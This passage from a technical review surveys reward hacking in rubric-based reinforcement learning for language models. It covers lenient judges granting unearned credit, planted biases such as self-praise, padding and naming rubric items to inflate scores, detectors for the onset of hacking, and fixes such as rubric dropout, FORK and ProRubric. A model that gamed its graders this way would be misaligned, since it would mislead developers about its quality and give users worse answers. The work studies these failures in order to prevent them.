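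| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200, and all five later checkpoints scored lower. By step 450 the model had lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter, but its figures work out to 19%). With the strong judge, the score rose until step 350 and then held roughly steady. Each result comes from a single training run.

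The panel's members are models too, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These scores support treating GPT-4o-mini as the weaker judge, but they don't justify trusting a panel member over GPT-OSS-120B when the two disagree. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credit that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may therefore have been deserved.

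Requiring all three panel models to reject a criterion helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judge models are equivalent to only about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### What the unearned credit was for

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in which the panel unanimously rejected a new credit and sorted them into three types. The table illustrates each type with an example based on the fever question.

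| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and an aspirin warning, and the answer gives only the dose |
| The judge treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for warning signs, and the answer says to see a doctor if worried |
| The judge accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the dose for this child's weight, and the answer discusses dosing in general |

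GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both models, and those proportions hardly changed during training. The researchers infer that the errors reflect general limits of judging by rubric. The classification method may have contributed to the similarity, though. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, described each case in a sentence that had to begin "The verifier failed because it", and a smaller model sorted the descriptions.

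Careful drafting should prevent many of the first type. In 32.9% of all cases, the criterion joined two requirements and the answer met only one. Li and colleagues had instructed their rubric writer to test one thing per criterion, but some criteria in the dataset evidently broke that rule. The judging instructions, like those in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, required the judge to accept a criterion only if the answer met all of it, but that was not enough either.

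*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tests more directly whether judges need to see the required content at all. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion, deleting everything that met the criterion but leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content therefore lowered the rate of credit by only 11 points more than removing generic statements did. Some of the original credits were probably unearned, which would leave little to delete, but that would also be a failure of the judge.

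In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient with a stent asks how often to return for checkups and whether that depends on where they live. One criterion requires the answer to ask for the patient's location. The judge gives credit to an answer that only notes that guidelines differ from place to place and never says how often to go. The problem also arises with criteria that people write. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench's physician-written criteria, the training score rose while the score from three stronger judges fell.

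One remedy is to have the judge give three scores per criterion: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. If the judge gives 0.9 for meeting the location criterion but 0.1 for the presence of a question about location, the answer gets 0.1. Removing these checks from the full method lowered the score by 1.2 points on HealthBench Hard and by 2.6 on a test of dental X-rays. Both differences are modest and come from single runs. Because the same judge gives all three scores, it may overlook an omission even when asked about it directly.

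*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that win high scores by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. For 41.2% of prompts, all eight answers from one trained model received full marks, so the rubric score could no longer separate them. When regrading, the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims and to quote the lines that supported each content criterion, then checked the quotations. A developer could use the same rule in training, though the judgments would be longer.

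### A stopping signal from the target model

Running three leading models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the target model. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the model considers those same answers with the rubric and without it:

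gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

Both averages are per token, so long answers do not dominate. If the average is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the model would write much the same answer with or without the rubric. The gap should therefore shrink toward zero while training teaches the model to meet the criteria, and stop shrinking when training starts to reward something else.

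In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, while the training score peaked at or just before the end. The gap's correlation with the reference score was 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, but any two curves that rise and then level off will be strongly correlated. The match in timing is more convincing, and it also held for larger models. The gap came closest to zero on the same step as the reference score's peak for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 75 steps away from it for the 32-billion-parameter model.

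The researchers tested two other explanations for the shrinking gap. One was that the answers written with the rubric were getting worse, but in medicine their reference score stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. The other was that longer answers alone shrank the gap, but answers grew most with the weak judge (to 4.1 times their original length in medicine), and in those runs the gap stopped shrinking.

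Stopping at the right moment gained little in these experiments. Across the three model sizes, picking the checkpoint by the training score lowered the reference score by 0.45 to 1.81 points, while picking it by the gap lowered it by at most 0.13. A better judge helped more, since the final medical model trained with the strong judge scored almost 4 points higher on HealthBench than the one trained with the weak judge. Because the gap measures closeness to the rubric, it cannot show whether the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues found that incomplete rubrics were a problem even with the strong judge.

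### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* tries to make a lenient judge harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for the reference score, because Claude costs at least 20 times as much. In ordinary training on medical rubrics, an 8-billion-parameter model's reference score on HealthBench Hard peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

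A constant difference in strictness can't explain this, because it would shift one curve up or down without bending it. GPT-4o-mini's errors were also almost all too lenient. At step 600, it gave credit that Claude refused on 41.5% of the criteria, and refused credit that Claude gave on only 2.5%. Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every answer reached the maximum length.

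The remedy is to leave a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three. A template that satisfies "is well organised" gets no reward for doing so when that criterion is left out. The judge still checks the whole list in one request, so the method requires no extra judging.

The method drops the same criteria for every answer in a GRPO group, which keeps their scores comparable. Suppose two identical answers each meet five of ten criteria. They get the same score if both are judged on the same five criteria. If the method drew five criteria separately for each answer, one could score 1 and the other 0 by luck, and training would favour the first for no reason.

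On average, dropping half the criteria halves every answer's lead over its group, and GRPO's scaling cancels the change. But a lead that comes from one criterion becomes less reliable than an equal lead spread over several. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, a 5-point lead from a single criterion with weight 5 becomes either 5 or 0, while a 5-point lead from five criteria with weight 1 usually becomes 2 or 3. The model should therefore learn more steadily from answers that are better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and their experiments do not establish it.

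The table shows reference scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, with and without dropping about half the criteria.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Peak score | Average, steps 400–600 | Credited only by the training judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

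Late in training, runs with dropout scored about 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science than runs without it. The model still got worse after its peak with dropout, but by less. In science, its score fell 16.4 points between the peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The difference remained when the runs were extended to two full passes through the data.

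The gain in medicine could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter model twice with the same dropout setting, and the two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1. Without dropout, the model averaged 23.2, so one run showed a gain of 3 points and the other showed none. The science result is stronger because dropout helped at all three model sizes, and the gain at 8 billion parameters was more than twice the 3.1-point difference between the two medicine runs.

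Random removal works less well when two criteria in a rubric cover the same thing. If each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and removed each group as a unit. For the largest model, this added 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science, but these gains could again be due to chance.

A developer who can find the peak will do better by stopping there than by continuing with dropout. In science, ordinary training reached 67.5 at its best checkpoint, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is more useful when the developer can't find the peak.

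### What decides when a habit takes hold

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they add one known bias to the judge:

training score = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the favoured feature

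The ordinary score, between 0 and 1, was the reference. Each bias favoured one of four features: particular wording (such as "feel free" in a closing line), a warm closing tone, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on medical prompts from HealthBench and on instruction-following prompts from VerInstruct, giving eight settings. Qwen3.5-27B gave the rubric scores and detected the features.

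They date the onset of reward hacking to the first step at which the average bonus passes a threshold and the feature is common among the highest-scoring answers. Six of the eight settings reached that point. The last column of the table covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It gives the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a weaker answer has it. A value below 1 means the feature was more common among weaker answers.

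| Prompts | Favoured feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular wording | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular wording | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Features that often accompanied good answers spread early, probably because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer, even before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise mostly came with weaker answers, so the bonus had to outweigh a lower rubric score. There were only six settings, but the pattern holds within each set of prompts.

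Hacking began earlier when the bonus was larger. For the favoured wording on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. How fast a feature then spread depended more on how easily the model could produce it than on the size of the bonus. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the wording every time but the format only 66% of the time. The wording spread from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 to 29 steps, while the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

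Self-praise was the slowest habit to appear and did the most damage. Training without an added bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. The models trained with the wording and tone biases scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they lost most of the benefit of training but still scored above the starting point.

Two settings showed no hacking, warm tone on VerInstruct and fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in the model's answers to those prompts. GRPO can only reinforce what the model writes. If a feature appears in one answer in a thousand, fewer than one group of eight in a hundred will contain it, so the bonus will rarely affect training. The researchers did not test this explanation. Longer training might also have produced hacking in these settings, since both self-praise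 runs would have looked safe if they had stopped at step 400.

These biases are simpler than natural ones, because one recognisable feature earns a large bonus on every prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues instead found unearned credit spread across thousands of different criteria, which is harder to spot in any single answer. Because the true onset of hacking is known in CHERRL, it can be used to test detectors. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, rubrics, answers and training scores from the six hacked runs, but not the ordinary rubric scores or the bonuses. The better of the agent's two versions placed the onset within 16 steps of the true one in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, which had the gradual format bias. It cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that read a few answers at fixed intervals missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The researchers report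 no results for the agent on the two runs without hacking, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

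## When a correctly applied rubric rewards worse answers

A better judge can stop a model from earning credit for criteria it has not met, but it can't help when the criteria reward the wrong answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a user who writes only "My baby has a fever." A model trained on rubrics replies with 10,890 characters, about four pages, and fails both criteria physicians wrote for the case. One requires that advice to seek emergency care not be so long or unclear that it distracts the parent from going.

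Researchers have proposed two explanations for why a correctly applied rubric can reward worse answers. One is that rubrics list what to include but leave out most of the faults to avoid. The other is that adding up separate verdicts lets a model make up for missing the main point by covering many minor ones.

### Verdicts with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the problem in the medical model they had trained with their strong judge, which made fewer errors. Their panel of three leading models compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. Its preference changed from the trained model with the rubric to the starting model without it on 304 (70%) of the 432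 prompts where both comparisons produced a majority winner.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

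Under the instructions for these ratings, the panel had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also had to rate factual correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two false claims and a 1 for five or more. Training had made the answers almost three times as long, so they could contain more errors and score lower even if each statement was as reliable as before.

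That seems to be roughly what happened. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from different points in training. Answers that met more of the criteria that called for including something tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). Counting errors is still reasonable, because a parent who acts on a false claim is worse off, but the lower rating doesn't show that the model's individual claims had become less reliable.

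The reversal was weaker on HealthBench. Of 718 prompts with a winner in both comparisons, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% with the rubric and the starting model on 57% without it. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with the physicians' rubrics, which put more weight on faults. But those rubrics weren't used in training or in the ratings without a rubric, so they can't explain why the panel rated the same trained model less harshly. A more likely reason is that its HealthBench answers had grown to only 1.7 times their original length.

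### Criteria that reward including something

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify the 12,956 criteria in the rubrics for the 500 prompts. The criteria in the first five rows of the table reward an answer for containing something, and together make up 90.2% of the weight. Those in the last two rows concern faults and make up 8.6%.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
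|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a suitable style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The model improved most on safety disclaimers, which it can add to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine. It got worse at avoiding particular faults. A rubric writer can list most of the facts that belong in an answer about fever, but an answer can be misleading, repetitive or overconfident in more ways than a list can cover.

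Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They trained each model once and did not try a rubric with a different balance, so they could not show that the lack of penalties caused the decline.

### Training with penalties for faults

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made that change in *Eat Your Precision*. They used the same starting model and medical prompts but a different training judge. They added two general criteria to one set of rubrics, requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. In another set, they increased the weights of the existing criteria about faults. They also designed a reward called FORK that scores every sentence.

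The table shows GPT-5.4's assessment of the results. Coverage is the weighted share of the rubric that an answer meets. For the win rate, GPT-5.4 compared answers without the rubric, using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Sentences both necessary and correct | Length in characters | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
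| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Sum, two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Sum, heavier weights on faults | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The two general criteria hardly helped, possibly because they carried too little weight. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified average about 26 criteria, so two more of average weight would make up only about 7% of the total. Another possible reason is that almost every answer of 9,000 characters contains a repetition or an error, so the answers in a GRPO group would seldom score differently on the new criteria.

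Giving more weight to a rubric's existing fault criteria doesn't penalize faults that the rubric never mentions. Yang and colleagues, who proposed leaving out random criteria during training, also tried reweighting the criteria instead and got lower scores than with the unmodified reward.

FORK does not need a list of faults. The judge checks whether each sentence is factually correct and which criteria it helps to address. Each criterion has one point of credit, which the sentences that address it share equally. If five sentences all tell the parent to see a doctor, each gets a fifth of a point from that criterion. The judge then sets a threshold, and sentences with less credit count as unnecessary. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and

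reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

This formula, the harmonic mean, favours answers that do reasonably well on both coverage and precision. An answer with 80% coverage and 20% precision gets 0.32, while one with 50% on each gets 0.5. A simple average would give both answers 0.5. When Ryu and colleagues trained with the average, precision was still high at 55.3%, but coverage fell to 26.2%. Adding scores can therefore restrain a model if precision counts for half the reward, though the model may then gain precision by covering less.

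The improvement is far too large to be noise, but the test favours FORK because the instructions for choosing a winner emphasise accuracy and brevity, which FORK rewards directly. With different instructions, FORK's win rate was 84.8%, but Ryu and colleagues did not report the weighted sums' results on that test. FORK also counts as necessary only what the rubric covers. If none of the fever criteria mention dehydration, a useful sentence about it lowers the reward.

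### Why a sum favours easy criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the sum. The study trained Qwen3-4B on generated medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. "Coverage" is the score on criteria that physicians wrote for each prompt. "Appropriateness" is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on for common situations, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Neither set was used in training, but the coverage criteria more closely resemble the training rubrics.

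Across three runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and average appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who reported only coverage would have seen an improvement. Appropriateness also fell sharply for Qwen3-8B, to 29.5.

Summing the criterion scores creates an incentive for this even if the judge makes no mistakes. If the model becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet a criterion, its expected reward rises by a tenth of that criterion's share of the weight, however hard the improvement is. A reminder to drink fluids adds as much reward as a correct decision about emergency care if the two have the same weight. The model can already write the reminder, so it will learn to include it sooner than it learns to make the correct decision. Such extras can outweigh a missing dose, as the bicarbonate example showed, and here the incentive also affects what the model learns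 to write.

Before any training, the researchers tested how edits to the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases changed the reward. Naming a specific rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while naming only the topic lowered it by 0.4. Recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about one point, so only naming a specific rubric item had a clear effect. An answer could therefore earn a higher reward after losing its key advice if it also named a rubric item it didn't discuss.

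### Rewarding complete groups

Their remedy, ProRubric, divides a rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it:

reward = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + Wₖgₖ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ)

W is the total weight of a group's criteria, ignoring minus signs, and g is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. An answer meets a criterion that describes a fault by avoiding that fault.

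Suppose three fever criteria form a group. Each has a weight of 1 in a rubric with a total weight of 10, and the model's chances of meeting them are independent. The table shows how much the expected reward rises if the model becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet one of them.

| Criterion | Current chance | Gain with a sum | Gain with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dose | 20% | 0.0100 | 0.0135 |
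| Warns against aspirin | 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0054 |
| Advises fluids | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0030 |

With the group, the expected gain from raising the chance of meeting one criterion is the group's share of the weight (0.3), times the increase (0.1), times the chance of meeting the other two criteria. That last chance is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the dose and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for fluids. Improving the dose therefore raises the expected reward 4.5 times as much as improving fluids, because the dose is usually the criterion that keeps the answer from completing the group.

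Grouping the criteria also makes rewards rarer. With these chances, about 53% of GRPO groups of eight answers would include at least one that meets all three criteria. If the chance of the right dose were 2%, this would fall to 7%, and the model would seldom learn anything from this part of the rubric.

Grouping alone can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, so ProRubric ends each group's description with a *failure clause*. The clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group's credit. In an ordinary sum, an answer can offset a deduction by adding more material, but nothing else in the group can restore this credit. When the researchers repeated their edits with ProRubric's reward, the needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points and naming an item raised it by only 2.2. Deleting the key advice still lowered it by just 2.2, perhaps because many of the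 original answers had not completed the relevant group.

In practice, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrites each group as a paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict per paragraph. No program checks the criteria separately and multiplies the results, so the formula only describes what the judge should do. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* keeps the criteria separate. A model labels each one as a core requirement, a refinement, a penalty or a condition of applicability, and marks which criteria depend on others. An answer gets no credit for a refinement if it fails the requirement that the refinement depends on.

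In one of ProRubric's training prompts, someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident asks what the cause could be. ProRubric puts the prompt's 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the likely examination and tests (36), and communicating clearly (20). The reward still adds the groups' scores together, so an answer that fails to send the person for urgent care but passes everything else earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%. An answer that recognises the emergency but explains the causes badly earns at most 49%. Yu and colleagues use a gate that sets the reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion. This gate would stop the first answer from earning 75% if recognising the emergency counted as essential.

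Training with ProRubric produced an appropriateness score of 36.8 and a coverage score of 35.0, compared with 26.0 and 32.1 for training on the sum. That recovers 38% of the lost appropriateness, but the score is still well below the starting model's 54.1. On 35 medical prompts, appending relevant but unrequested material still raised ProRubric's reward by 49 points, compared with 41 for the sum. Answers averaged 9,800 characters after training with ProRubric, 11,700 after training on the sum, and 3,000 from the starting model.

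### Comparing the explanations

When the researchers grouped the original criteria without changing a word or adding failure clauses, appropriateness rose to 34.9, so a lack of penalties was not the whole problem. With ProRubric's rewritten groups but no failure clauses, it was 34.5. Both scores differ from the full method's 36.8 by no more than the variation between runs, so grouping accounts for most of the gain.

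The all-or-nothing rule does not seem essential. A version of ProRubric that gives partial credit for each group scored 36.3, and a single rating for the whole list scored 36.7. In all these methods, the judge considers related criteria together instead of scoring each one separately. The calculation with three probabilities shows one way to change the incentive, but the experiments don't show that this change explains the improvement.

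The same paper also provides evidence for missing criteria. In a further test, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Its weight was the rubric's previous total divided by the number of ProRubric groups, so it made up 17% to 33% of the new total. The table shows appropriateness with and without this criterion.

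| How the reward combines criteria | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Single rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Replacing the sum with ProRubric adds 10.8 points, adding the new criterion while keeping the sum adds 8.2, and making both changes adds 17.1. The combined gain is close to the 19.0 points that the separate gains total, so the two changes probably address mostly separate problems. The new criterion's larger weight may explain why it helped much more than Ryu and colleagues' two general criteria, although the projects measured different things.

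The added criterion has an advantage on this test because it closely matches the physicians' criteria. It also mainly penalizes length. The judge rejected 54% of the starting model's answers on this criterion, 82% after the researchers padded them with rubric terms, and only 57% after they deleted the key sentence. Even with both changes, appropriateness remained at least 10 points below the starting model's.

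Other changes kept the criteria separate and still summed their scores. The table compares these changes with grouping and shows the effect of the KL penalty, which limits how far training moves the model.

| Training method | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
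| Sum, KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

Shortening answers by 42% barely changed their appropriateness, so removing excess length is not enough by itself. But the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the starting model's, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen at equal length. The strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness but kept only about a third of the coverage gain. Combining ProRubric with the weaker penalty worked better, keeping nearly half of ProRubric's coverage gain and losing only about 6 points of appropriateness.

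The researchers also fine-tuned the starting model on answers from the same collection as the rubrics, each the highest-scoring of six under its rubric. Unlike with reinforcement learning, appropriateness rose, reaching 66.3. HealthBench coverage was level with ProRubric's. A rubric may therefore be good enough to choose among existing answers but a poor target for a model that can write new ones. Fine-tuning made the model worse in other ways, including a 5-point fall on GPQA Diamond.

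### How much depends on the judge

The appropriateness score fell with all three judges, but by different amounts. It fell by 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge used for the main results, by 19.3 points (from 33.7 to 14.4) with GPT-5.6-luna, and by 8.2 points with Doubao-lite, which is related to the training judge. GPT-5.6-luna ranked the training methods in nearly the same order as DeepSeek, although it scored grouping with the original wording slightly higher than ProRubric.

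Differences between the two judges' verdicts suggest that unearned credit also contributed to the collapse. Before training, Doubao-lite accepted and DeepSeek rejected 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria tested. After training with a sum, that share was 44% to 46%. The model may have learned a style that the whole Doubao family overrates. The experiment varied the aggregation and kept the training judge fixed, so it shows that aggregation matters, but not that the rubric alone caused the collapse. Grouping might also help because a judge makes fewer mistakes when it gives a handful of verdicts at once instead of 20 or 30.

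DeepSeek's verdicts agree with physicians' verdicts (balanced F1 of 0.62) almost as well as physicians agree with one another (0.65). The gap is wider for complex answers, at 0.45 versus 0.57, which is a weakness when the trained model writes long, complex replies.

### Subjects where answers improved

The researchers trained separate models for medicine, science, dialogue and writing. They scored 200 answers per subject on whether they dealt with the main request first, fitted the user's situation, avoided unnecessary material, and separated established claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how the average score changed over three runs and how two edits affected the sum before training.

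| Subject | Change after training with a sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medical rubrics give the most credit for just naming an item, and medicine has the largest fall, which fits the explanation based on easily met criteria. In science, naming an item earns no credit because the criteria require things such as complete derivations. The model has to add real content to score higher, and it still adds too much. Grouping the original science criteria recovered no more than 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups, so the wording of the criteria matters in science too.

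Writing fits neither explanation well. Its rubrics give almost as much credit for unrequested material as the medical rubrics do, and the reward is again a sum, yet the answers improved. A lack of penalties does not predict which subjects' answers got worse either, because the science answers got worse even though only the science rubrics had negative weights for faults. With only four subjects, the researchers could not separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

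They suggest that the writing model may work new material into the text instead of appending it. But when they edited answers in both ways, adding similar amounts of material, its position made little difference to the reward. A simpler possibility is that the starting model's writing lacked detail. Writing had the lowest initial score of the four subjects, and a story can benefit from detail that would make a medical recommendation hard to find.

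When judges compared writing from the trained and starting models without seeing a rubric, DeepSeek consistently preferred the trained model in 292 of 300 comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 266. They disagreed about science. DeepSeek preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the starting model in 151 and the trained model in 15, with no consistent preference in the rest. The trained model's science answers were more complete but much more repetitive, so which answers are better depends on how a reader weighs completeness against repetition. Neither this project nor those by Mahmoud and Ryu measured which answers people preferred.

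## Revising criteria as the target model improves

A rubric that works well at the start of training can become less useful as the target model improves. More answers meet every criterion, and when all the answers to a prompt get the same score, they provide no training signal for GRPO. The model may also develop faults that nobody had seen when the rubric was written.

Ties can appear within a few dozen training steps. In *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, the average score on fixed rubrics reached the mid-90s (out of 100) within about 25 steps and stayed there. *RARE* (2026) trains a model to write scripts and counts the original criteria on which all eight scripts in a group have at some point received full credit. That count can only rise, but it rose faster later in training.

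The faults that appear as a model improves can be hard to predict. *DR Tulu* trained a model on a single request for a survey paper about a method of combining search with text generation, and some of its answers contained Python code. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) found a similar problem when revising the software around an agent instead of training the model. As the agent changed, a fixed rubric covered fewer of its current failures.

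A developer can prepare for the target model's improvement before training by writing criteria that distinguish among answers that are all better than those the model usually gives. The developer can instead change the criteria during training.

### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a mathematical argument for concentrating on the best answers. They measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the starting model's answers to the same prompt, so an answer with quality 0.9 is better than 90% of them. They then assume that:

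- the score depends only on true quality, though it may put answers in the wrong order
- the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the ranks are
- training finds the best possible balance between a high score and the KL penalty.

Under the last assumption, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The trained model's expected win rate against the starting model is then

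win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

where u is a score and q(u) is the true quality of the answers that receive it. This is an average of true quality in which high-scoring answers count far more than low-scoring ones. At β = 0.1, training makes an answer with a score of 1.0 about 2.7 times as likely, relative to one with a score of 0.9, as it was before. At β = 0.02, the factor is about 148.

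If the score ranks every answer correctly, q(u) = u. If it instead reverses the top tenth, the best answer scores 0.9, an answer with quality 0.9 scores 1.0, and q(u) = 1.9 − u for scores above 0.9. The table gives the formula's results for two penalties.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Share of the trained model's answers with scores above 0.9 | 63% | 99% |
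| Win rate, correct ranking | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| Win rate, top tenth reversed | 0.890 | 0.919 |
| Win rate, bottom tenth reversed | 0.900 | 0.980 |

Reversing the ranking of the bottom tenth of answers lowers the win rate by only about one millionth at β = 0.1, because the trained model almost never writes those answers. Reversing the top tenth lowers it by one percentage point at β = 0.1 and by six at β = 0.02. With the top tenth reversed, reducing the penalty raises the win rate to a peak of about 0.925, near β = 0.04, and then lowers it towards 0.90. So even a score that ranks nine-tenths of answers correctly can make quality rise and then fall as training goes further. The divergence is the same whether the ranking is right or wrong, so you can't detect the error by measuring how far the model has moved.

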